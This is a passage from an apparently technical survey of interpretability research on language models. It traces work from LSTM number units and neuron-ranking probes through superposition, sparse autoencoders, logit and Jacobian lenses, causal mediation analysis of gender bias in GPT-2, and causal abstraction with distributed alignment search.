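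The result may not be typical, because the network was trained only on product reviews, where tracking sentiment is unusually useful. On reviews of local businesses, the classifier's accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the labelled data grew ten-thousandfold, and ended slightly below that of a classifier that counts short sequences of words. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network had learned little about topics such as hospitality and location, which product reviews rarely mention.

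### Two units that remember a plural

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, worked out how a few units interact. They tested whether an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, with 1,300 units in two layers, assigned a higher probability to "greet" than to "greets" after "the boys near the car". They then set each unit to zero in turn and repeated the test. On the hardest sentences, zeroing made a large difference for only two units.

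| Beginning of the sentence | Whole network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car … | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| the boy near the cars … | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| the boys … | 100% | little change | little change |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the network fails to track plural subjects without unit 776 and singular ones without unit 988. Lakretz and colleagues recorded the gates of both units to see how they store grammatical number. An LSTM unit can preserve a value by keeping its forget gate f near 1 and its input gate i near 0. Unit 776 did roughly this between "boys" and the verb, so "car" could not overwrite the plural.

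To find what controls the gates, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict how many phrases are open at each word, and examined the units with the largest weights. One of them, unit 1150, became active at the subject and dropped right after the verb, even when another clause stood between them. Its connections to the forget gates of the two number units were 8 and 11 standard deviations above the average incoming connection, and those to their input gates were 16 and 7 below. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes f towards 1 and i towards 0, preserving the stored number. When it turns negative at the end of the clause, it has the opposite effect and the number units can update.

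The researchers called this a "neural circuit" in March 2019, a year before the circuits work on image models began to appear. They can fairly claim to have been the first to explain a language model's behaviour through the weights between identified units. But they covered only three units, which they found with ablations and a regression before they examined any weights.

They also found that the network stores grammatical number redundantly. Agreement between neighbouring words survived the removal of any one unit, because ten other units record the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten together damaged this agreement. A follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), compared the network with human readers. The gate analysis had no direct successor in transformers, which have no cell state for gates to protect.

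### Ranking every neuron

Testing units one at a time works when a single unit matters a great deal. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, wanted a ranking of all neurons for any linguistic property. They trained a linear probe by minimising

−Σ log p(correct label | z) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

where z holds the activations and θ the probe's weights. The λ₁ term concentrates the weight on few neurons. On its own it would tend to pick one of several correlated neurons and drop the others, so the λ₂ term spreads the weight across such groups. Neurons with the largest absolute weights come first in the ranking.

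A probe trained on all the neurons of a translation encoder scored 93.5% on English parts of speech. When the researchers silenced all but the top tenth of the ranked neurons, the same probe scored 69.8%, compared with 15.8% when only the bottom tenth remained. New probes trained on just those neurons scored 89.1% for the top tenth and 80.6% for the bottom tenth. This suggests that the information is concentrated in some neurons but still available in almost all of them. However, giving each word its most frequent tag scores 91.6%, so most of what both new probes learned could be word identity.

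Dalvi and colleagues found that properties covering few words, such as months of the year, needed only a couple of neurons, while nouns and verbs needed dozens. Individual neurons did not always match a property exactly; the ten words that most activated the "month" neuron included "presidential". Another neuron had strongly positive activations for present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative activations for past-tense verbs.

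A companion paper with the same six researchers, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, needed no labels at all. They reasoned that if separately trained networks all develop a similar neuron, it is probably important. The main score for neuron i in network m was its best match anywhere else:

score(i, m) = max over neurons j in other networks of | correlation(i, j) |

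The researchers studied a layer of 500 neurons in an English–Spanish system. Erasing the 50 highest-ranked neurons lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the 50 lowest-ranked lowered it by 2 or 3. They credit the idea of matching neurons across networks to a 2016 study of image models, so in this case NLP borrowed from vision.

Bau and colleagues then tried to control translations. For each English verb in the past tense, they set the neuron that best predicted tense to a value typical of the present tense, and checked the verb in the Spanish output. This changed past to present 67% of the time and present to past 49%. It was harder to switch between singular and plural (37%) or change grammatical gender (21%), even with five neurons at once. They suspected that these properties are spread over more neurons.

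The paper also ranked directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons that two networks share. Erasing five of these directions lowered the BLEU score by about 15 points, nearly as much as erasing 50 individual neurons. So NLP researchers had evidence by 2018 that the best unit of analysis might be a direction instead of a neuron.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the probe ranking to BERT and similar transformers. Predicting word structure took fewer neurons than predicting syntax, and properties were spread over more neurons in BERT than in XLNet. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) criticised such studies for judging a ranking with the same probe that produced it, and for finding neurons that encode a property without showing that the model uses them. Dalvi and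 colleagues' data support the second criticism, since erasing neurons in order of their part-of-speech ranking hurt translation less than erasing them in order of the label-free ranking.

### Neurons with several meanings

A more basic objection is that many neurons seem to be polysemantic, with several unrelated meanings. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, an essay on the field's history, Nguyen and colleagues first identified such neurons in deep networks in 2016, and Chris Olah first stressed how much they hinder interpretation in 2018. Neuroscientists had described the same thing in brains, as "mixed selectivity", perhaps as early as 1998.

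The usual way to interpret a neuron in a text model is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for what they share. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google showed how easily this method can mislead. When they applied it to BERT with several datasets, a single neuron could appear to represent a clear concept in each dataset, but a different concept every time. They called this an "interpretability illusion". Any one dataset covers only a narrow range of English, so its top sentences can share a feature by accident. They saw the same effect with combinations of neurons, so studying these combinations, or directions, instead of single neurons does not remove the risk.

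Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. It is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In a small example of the kind that Elhage and colleagues analysed in 2022, a network must store three features in two numbers. It gives the features directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. To read feature i from the stored pair of numbers x, it computes ReLU(w_i · x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

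- If only feature 1 is active, x = w₁. The three products are 1, −½ and −½, and after ReLU they are 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right.
- If features 1 and 2 are both active, x = w₁ + w₂. The results are ½, ½ and 0. The network identifies the right features but gets their strength wrong.

The scheme therefore suits features that rarely occur together. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, any given pair is active together on one input in 10,000. The scheme also produces polysemantic neurons. If w₁ lies along the horizontal axis, the horizontal coordinate responds to all three features, so anyone who studies it alone will find a mixture of them.

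The idea appeared in NLP early. In January 2016 Arora and colleagues proposed that the vector of an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of vectors for its senses:

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie, clothing) + α₂ v(tie, drawn match) + …

Arora and colleagues described a word's senses as lying in "linear superposition" in its static word vector. The essay on the field's history instead names a 2016 piece by Gabriel Goh as perhaps the first on the superposition hypothesis for deep networks, with a possible 1997 precursor in neuroscience. Goh's piece concerned the internal features of networks, so each could be the first in its own area.

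### Sparse codes for word vectors

If features overlap, researchers have to separate them without knowing in advance what they are. The standard method is sparse coding, which searches for a large set of directions, called a dictionary, so that any given input can be rebuilt from just a few of them. The method comes from neuroscience, where Olshausen and Field used it in 1996 to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges.

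Faruqui and colleagues applied the method to word vectors in 2015. They chose a dictionary D and a code a_i for each word vector x_i to minimise

Σ_i ( ‖x_i − D a_i‖² + λ ‖a_i‖₁ ) + τ ‖D‖²

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards codes with few active entries, and the third keeps the dictionary from growing without limit. To test whether the new dimensions were easier to understand, the researchers showed people a group of words that scored high on one dimension, plus one intruder. People picked out the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones.

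Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to find word senses, representing each word with at most five of about 2,000 directions. In their account, the directions correspond to topics of discourse, so the code for "tie" includes one direction for clothing and another for sports results.

SPINE, which Subramanian and colleagues published in 2018, replaced this search with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. The encoder computes a code z directly from a word vector, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from z. SPINE limits every entry of z to between 0 and 1 and minimises

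average ‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ_h max(0, ρ_h − ρ\*)² + λ₂ average Σ_h z_h (1 − z_h)

where x̂ is the reconstruction, ρ_h is the average activation of unit h over the vocabulary, and ρ\* is a target such as 0.15. The second term applies only to units that are active too often. The third is zero when an entry is exactly 0 or 1, so it discourages values in between. On the intruder test, people scored about 68% with SPINE's dimensions and 23% with the original vectors from GloVe, a popular alternative to word2vec.

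In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to BERT, learning a single dictionary for activations from all of its layers. Some entries separated the senses of a word, such as "left" as a direction and as a verb. Others, mostly in higher layers, responded to patterns that span a whole passage. The link to neuroscience is unusually direct because Bruno Olshausen, who had introduced sparse coding for vision 25 years earlier, was one of the paper's four authors.

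### Sparse autoencoders from 2022 on

In December 2022 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge proposed autoencoders as a way to take features out of superposition, and two widely read papers followed in 2023, one by Cunningham and colleagues and one by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. A basic sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e), x̂ = W_d z + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_h z_h

where x is an activation from the language model. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and z_h is how active that feature is. The columns have to keep a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could halve every z_h and double the columns, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

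The SAE's architecture is almost the same as SPINE's, and the main difference is the penalty. SPINE limits how often a unit is active across the whole vocabulary and pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The SAE penalizes activation on every input in proportion to its size, which causes a side effect known as shrinkage. If a single feature of length 1 has true strength a and the SAE estimates it as z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz. This is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so the SAE underestimates the strength by λ/2. Later designs changed the penalty to avoid this.

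| Work | Vectors it decomposes | How it finds the code |
|---|---|---|
| Faruqui, 2015 | Static word vectors | Sparse coding |
| Arora, 2016 | Static word vectors | Sparse coding |
| SPINE, 2018 | Static word vectors | Autoencoder |
| Yun, 2021 | BERT's activations | Sparse coding |
| SAEs, from 2022 | Activations, mostly of GPT-style models | Autoencoder |

Every ingredient of the SAE had thus been published in NLP by 2021, though not in one paper. The SAE papers cite some of this work. Cunningham and colleagues name Yun's study as one of the few earlier attempts to learn such dictionaries from pretrained models and credit Sharkey's report as their motivation. Bricken and colleagues cite Arora for superposition. But *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* traces SAEs to Olshausen and Field, a 2013 paper on autoencoders by Makhzani and Frey, and Yun, and does not mention Faruqui, Arora or SPINE.

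SPINE clearly came first in applying sparse autoencoders to language vectors. It adapted a design by Makhzani and Frey, so Bricken and colleagues could easily have reached a similar one later from the same source. They mainly added scale, training on billions of activations from a small transformer, whereas SPINE decomposed one vector per word in a vocabulary. They also rated how well a person could explain each unit, from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median sparse autoencoder feature scored 12.

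### Do SAE features reflect what the model learned?

Interpretable features are weaker evidence of learned computation than they seem. In 2025 researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on transformers with random weights, much as earlier probing studies had used untrained LSTMs. An automated test of how well short descriptions fit the features gave similar scores for random and trained models. The text itself may contain sparse features that a random network preserves, or the random network may create sparse structure. The researchers accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but the usual average scores can't be used to identify them.

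SAEs have also had trouble matching plain probes. In 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two on 113 classification datasets, including under conditions that should favour SAEs, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. SAE features did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve on the best ordinary method. Google DeepMind researchers reported similarly disappointing results that year, and *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* describes their report as the point at which discontent turned into a crisis. The researchers in these comparisons already had labels for what they wanted to detect, which favours a probe, whereas the case for SAEs is that they can find features nobody thought to label.

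The features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds depend on the size of its dictionary. A small dictionary misses features, and a larger one splits a single feature into several narrower ones. The word-and-role structure that Zhang and McCoy fitted to activations suggests why SAE features might be combinations. Their sentences allow 159 pairs of word and role (77 nouns in two roles each, plus 5 verbs), so a dictionary with 159 entries could rebuild any of these activations from three active entries. It would have separate entries for "chef as subject" and "chef as object", and nothing to show that both concern a chef.

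### Reading a vector as words

In August 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, posted a method on the forum LessWrong that needs neither labels nor a dictionary. The "logit lens" takes the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model normally applies only to its final vector, and applies it to the vector h_ℓ at an earlier layer:

guess at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U h_ℓ)

In GPT-2, the logit lens often showed a plausible next word well before the last layer, and later layers refined it. The method is reasonable because the final vector is h_ℓ plus whatever the later blocks contribute, although the lens leaves out those contributions. Saphra and Wiegreffe group it with probes whose design follows the model's own processing, and note that critics consider it a largely incomplete causal explanation, as they did earlier probes.

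Geva and colleagues used a similar reading to interpret feed-forward layers, in a paper that first appeared in December 2020. They wrote the layer as a memory:

FF(x) = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

Here k_i, the "key", is the pattern that neuron i responds to, and v_i, the "value", is the vector it adds to the stream. People looked for patterns in the 25 text fragments that most activated each of 160 keys sampled from a 16-layer language model. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in lower layers mostly responded to surface patterns such as a shared last word, and keys in upper layers to topics.

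"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" interpreted each neuron's value vector, v_i, by multiplying it by the model's output matrix and taking the top word. In the upper layers, this word matched the one that followed the text fragment that most strongly activated the neuron's key about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random word. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it, so a layer's output is usually a compromise among many neurons. Researchers later built on these findings to edit individual facts in a model.

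The logit lens works poorly in early layers, where the vectors are not yet in a form that W_U can read. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues trained a correction for each layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a version that estimates the correction from the model itself. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, write this Jacobian lens, or J-lens, as

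softmax(W_U J̄_ℓ h_ℓ)

where J̄_ℓ measures how a small change at layer ℓ changes the final layer, averaged over many texts and positions. Setting J̄_ℓ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens. Suppose a middle layer holds a vector for "capital of France" that a later block converts into "Paris". The logit lens misses "Paris" because the conversion has not happened yet, whereas the J-lens can include its average effect.

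Dimofte and colleagues used the J-lens to decide where to place probes. Two models had to navigate a grid, reasoning in text before each move, and a probe had to predict the move from one activation. The researchers picked the positions where the lens gave the highest total probability to words about direction. For GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random positions was right 75.1% of the time at the positions picked with the J-lens, 69.8% at those picked with the logit lens, and 65.5% at random ones. The researchers still needed the probe, because using the J-lens's top-rated direction as the prediction scored only 26.6%, where chance was 25%.

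### The return to neurons in 2026

SAEs rest on the assumption that neurons are too tangled to study directly. Cammarata, who had helped establish that view, withdrew it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which re-examines the image model that supplied the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. In 2020 Cammarata, Olah and colleagues had described a car feature that seemed to spread into dog neurons, and interpreted this as superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. With ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret.

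Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that about 7% have two related jobs. By this count, Dalvi's tense neuron would have one job for positive activations and another for negative ones. Apparent mixtures often reflect how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

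A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7%. The definition of "one job" explains part of the gap between that figure and the 90%, and better tools and newer models may also explain part of it. Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on where one sets the thresholds.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the claim in more detail on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used these descriptions to judge with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test was easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the second model simulated a neuron's activity word by word, and the simulated activity repaired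 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply published within weeks, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons that 23 models need for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply did not test the claim that most neurons have one job, but its counts mean that a full account of one prediction in a large model would involve a very long list of neurons, however clear each one is.

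Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, focus on what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what makes it fire. They read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, which updates Geva's experiment on values. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes to the answer both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could still serve unrelated purposes in different texts.

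These results don't necessarily rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like it occurs in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, and that having it in the neurons as well would create too much interference. In the smallest GPT-2, for example, 36,864 neurons across 12 layers all write to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. On this view, neurons may be a good unit of analysis for the feed-forward layers, while the residual stream still needs dictionaries or probes.

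In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked neurons without labelled examples and found that these neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding a neuron's output vector steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

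## How did NLP researchers test which internal parts cause a behaviour?

NLP researchers changed activations while a model was running and measured how its output changed. Mueller and colleagues find the first hints of this approach in 2017 and 2018, and credit a 2020 study of gender bias with popularising it. Deleting a property, as in amnesic probing, can show that a model needs that information, but not how the model uses it. Other researchers gave an activation a specific new value and checked whether the output changed in a specific way.

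### Correcting an LSTM with a probe

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM language model that sometimes chose the wrong verb form when other words separated the verb from its subject. They tested it on 41 English sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, which kept the grammar but replaced the content words at random. The LSTM passed a sentence if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

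The researchers first used probes to find where the errors began. In the LSTM's second layer, probes for the verb's number were right about 90% of the time on sentences the LSTM handled correctly, and 62–65% on sentences it got wrong. Probes trained separately for each word position showed that accuracy on the failing sentences was already lower at the subject, before any misleading noun appeared. They therefore intervened at the subject.

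Once the LSTM had read the subject, they paused it and had a probe predict the verb's number from the current activation h. They computed the probe's error E relative to the correct number and changed the activation to

h − 0.5 · ∂E/∂h

The gradient ∂E/∂h points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting it moves h slightly towards values that the probe classifies as the correct number. They did this for the hidden state and the cell state in both layers. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence without further intervention.

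| Sentences | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense | 70.7% | 75.6% |

In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", for example, the LSTM scored "suggest" at −5.70 and "suggests" at −5.75 before the correction, where a higher score means a more likely word. After the correction, "suggests" scored −5.69 and "suggest" −6.44, while the scores of the words between the subject and verb hardly changed. Probes at later words also predicted grammatical number more accurately, even from the LSTM's gates, which the researchers had not edited.

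These gains show that the activations the probe reads affect the LSTM's choice of verb, which a probe's accuracy cannot show. A control, such as an equally large change in a random direction, would have made the evidence stronger, but Giulianelli and colleagues report none. The gains don't mean that the LSTM got better at grammar, because the researchers used the correct answer to compute each correction. Even with these corrections, the LSTM still failed on about 15% of the original sentences.

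Later researchers steered transformers by adding a fixed "steering vector" to the residual stream instead of computing a new correction for each sentence. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) list Giulianelli's experiment and interventions on image generators among the forerunners of this method. They caution that steering can produce activations that no real input would, so it may control a model without revealing how the model works.

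### Direct and indirect effects

To make this correction, Giulianelli and colleagues had to choose a property and train a probe for it. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues measured how much of a behaviour passes through each neuron or attention head without using a probe. They used causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics.

They explain it with an example from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causality. A drug acts on a disease, but it also gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Aspirin is a mediator here, because part of the drug's effect passes through it. One can then define three effects:

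- The total effect is the difference in health between taking the drug and not taking it.
- The natural direct effect is the difference the drug makes if each patient takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.
- The natural indirect effect is the difference in health if patients don't take the drug but do take the aspirin they would have taken with it.

Nobody can observe all of this in one patient, because a patient either took the drug or did not. Medical researchers therefore have to compare different people and make assumptions. NLP researchers can avoid this problem by running a language model on the same sentence repeatedly and changing one thing each time.

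In Vig and colleagues' study, changing a word in the text corresponds to giving the drug, and a neuron or head corresponds to the aspirin. The outcome is the model's preference between two continuations. For "The nurse said that", they define

y = p(he) / p(she)

A value below 1 follows the stereotype that nurses are women, and a model with no preference would have y = 1. The change to the text replaces "nurse" with "man". Let z be the mediator, and let z_nurse and z_man be its values when the model reads each word. The three effects are

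total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

natural direct effect = y(man, with z = z_nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(nurse, with z = z_man) / y(nurse) − 1

and the researchers average each one over many sentences.

For "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y(nurse) is about 0.14. For "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, so y(man) is about 13.1. The total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

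To find a neuron's indirect effect, one first runs the model on "The man said that" and saves the neuron's activation at "man". One then runs it on "The nurse said that", overwrites the same neuron at "nurse" with the saved value, and lets the later layers continue from there. If y rose from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1. The full set of runs looks like this:

| Run | Text | The neuron's value comes from |
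|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The nurse said that | "nurse" |
| For the total effect | The man said that | "man" |
| For the direct effect | The man said that | "nurse" |
| For the indirect effect | The nurse said that | "man" |

Vig and colleagues call the total effect a measure of gender bias, but it also includes the harmless knowledge that men are usually called "he". A model with no stereotype about nurses would have y(nurse) = 1. If it still continued "The man said that" with "he", its total effect would be 13.1 / 1 − 1 = 12.1, not zero. The logarithm of the total effect correlated moderately (0.35 to 0.45) with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is, which is some evidence that the measure does capture bias.

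### Gender bias in GPT-2

For the neuron experiments, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 examples. For the attention heads, they adapted two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. They changed the text by replacing "she" with "he".

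They ran both kinds of experiment on five sizes of GPT-2, plus a copy of the small model with random weights.

| Model | Parameters | Total effect, professions | Total effect, Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117 million | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Distilled | 82 million | 130.9 | 0.12 |
| Small | 117 million | 112.3 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 345 million | 116.0 | 0.77 |
| Large | 774 million | 96.9 | 0.75 |
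| XL | 1,558 million | 225.2 | 1.05 |

The random model shows almost no effect, so the trained models must have learned the association from text. On Winobias, the effect mostly grows with model size. However, these figures exclude examples with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. With all 160 examples instead of the selected 87, the small model's effect falls from 0.25 to 0.12.

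Vig and colleagues tested heads as mediators by replacing their attention weights rather than their outputs. They ran GPT-2 on the text with "she" but gave each head the attention weights it would have had with "he". The words before the pronoun are the same in both texts, and GPT-2 cannot use later words, so the vectors at "nurse" and "farmer" are the same too. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of where a head attends. It cannot detect a head that attends to the same words in both texts but copies different information from the pronoun itself.

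The largest effects came from a few heads in the middle layers. In the small model, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. The random model showed no such concentration. Many of the other 134 heads in the small model reduce the effect, so a few strong positive heads can match the total for all 144.

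One of the three strongest heads attended directly to the person who fits the stereotype, another to the words after that person, and the third to the other person. Vig had already found the first of these by looking at attention patterns, and the coreference head that Clark and colleagues found in BERT was in the same layer, 5 of 12. The earlier method had therefore found a head that affects the model's behaviour, although it could not show this effect.

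The heads also acted mostly independently. The sum of their separate indirect effects differed by at most 11.3% from the effect of changing them all at once. For neurons in the small model, the separate effects added up to only 4.0, while changing all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify each other.

Part of that gap may come from using a ratio as the outcome. Suppose changing any one of ten neurons doubles y, whatever the others do. Each neuron has an indirect effect of 1, so the sum is 10. Changing all ten multiplies y by 2¹⁰, so their combined effect is 1,023, even though no neuron influences another. Vig and colleagues report that their findings also hold for several other outcome measures, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

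About 4% of the small model's neurons were enough to match the effect of all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the embedding or the first layer. This is less informative than the result for heads, because replacing every embedding value at "nurse" with those at "man" is the same as changing the word, so large effects there are expected.

More surprisingly, the direct and indirect effects of the heads added up to roughly the total effect, which is guaranteed in a linear system but not in a transformer. In every GPT-2 model except the distilled one, more of the effect passed through the heads' attention weights than around them. Two other models that predict text from left to right gave similar results. For BERT, the results depended on how the researchers scored continuations of more than one word.

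Researchers can also use mediation analysis to study behaviours unrelated to gender. For instance, they can change "key" to "keys" and use the ratio of "are" to "is" as the outcome. In 2021, Finlayson and colleagues applied the method to subject–verb agreement, which Giulianelli and colleagues had earlier studied with a probe.

### Does BERT follow a three-step algorithm?

Mediation analysis can show that a component affects a model's behaviour, but not what its activation represents. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, wrote down an algorithm and then tested whether an activation in BERT behaves like one of the algorithm's variables.

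The task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. They built a dataset called MoNLI, with 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in a single noun. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", because all flowers are plants. With "not", the direction reverses, so "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers". A short algorithm, which they call INFER, solves every pair:

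1. Find the relation between the two nouns and store it in a variable, lexrel.
2. If the sentences contain "not", return the reverse of lexrel.
3. Otherwise, return lexrel.

After training on a standard dataset, BERT got 94.4% of the pairs without "not" right but only 2.2% of those with it, so it was almost always ignoring the negation. After further training on negated pairs, it scored 90.0% on negated pairs with nouns that it had not seen in that training. This result is consistent with a model that runs INFER, but a model could reach the same answers in another way.

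Geiger, Richardson and Potts considered 36 places where BERT might store lexrel, namely the activations at the two nouns and at the marker token that opens the text, in each of 12 layers. They first probed for the algorithm's variable, as Hupkes and colleagues had done for arithmetic. Probes could read lexrel at 34 of the 36 places, so probing did little to narrow the search.

They then used what they called an interchange intervention. They ran BERT on example j and saved the activation at one place, then ran it on example i with the saved activation in that place. If the activation plays the role of lexrel, INFER predicts the result:

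- If lexrel is the same in i and j, the answer to i should stay the same.
- If lexrel differs, the answer to i should flip.

Suppose example i pairs "These are not trees" with "These are not elms". "Trees" is more general than "elms", and the negation reverses the relation, so the correct answer is "entails". In example j, the first noun, "pugs", is more specific than the second, "dogs". Copying j's activation into i should make BERT combine j's specific-to-general relation with the "not" in i. The "not" reverses that relation, so the answer should change to "neutral".

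This test is stricter than checking whether an activation has any effect, because it also predicts which swaps should have no effect. After a pilot with random swaps, the researchers chose the activation at the second sentence's noun in layer 3 and swapped it between every pair of examples, about 7 million swaps. They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap gave the result INFER predicts, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

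A group could pass trivially if all its examples had the same lexrel and no swap changed anything, but in each group many swaps did change the answer. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸, so the results are not a coincidence. They are narrow, which fits the word "partially" in the title, since the largest group is less than 4% of the dataset and covers only 13 of its 69 more specific nouns.

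Geiger, Richardson and Potts suggest several reasons why larger groups might exist. BERT could store the relation in different places for different sentences, their search was not exhaustive, and a whole activation might be too large a unit to swap. Later work investigated the last possibility.

### From swapped activations to learned subspaces

The idea behind the test became a general theory called causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is an abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm:

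τ(network after intervention I) = algorithm after intervention τ(I)

Here τ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Real networks rarely satisfy this exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because researchers start with an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network.

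*Causal Abstraction* treats several other methods, including mediation analysis, as special cases. A set of neurons fully mediates an effect when the network simplifies to a chain of three variables, from input to mediator to output. Removing a property corresponds to an even simpler model that has an on–off switch but no variable for the property's values, so removal can show that the network uses a property but not how it uses it.

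The early tests assumed that each variable has its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can go wrong with a network that has two inputs and two neurons. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, and the network should output "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

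h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It gets all four inputs right. Now take the input (0, 1) and try to change x₁ to 1 by copying h₁ from the input (1, 1). This gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". The algorithm predicts "true", and the test fails.

The network still represents the two inputs separately, but each is spread across both neurons. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20° recovers x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first coordinate after this rotation, then undoing the rotation, gives a sum of 1.88 and the output "true", as predicted.

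Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations automatically. It copies only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace:

h_new = h_base + P Pᵀ (h_source − h_base)

The columns of P are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. Training adjusts P, but not the network's weights, so that the output after each swap matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that also learns the number of dimensions, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

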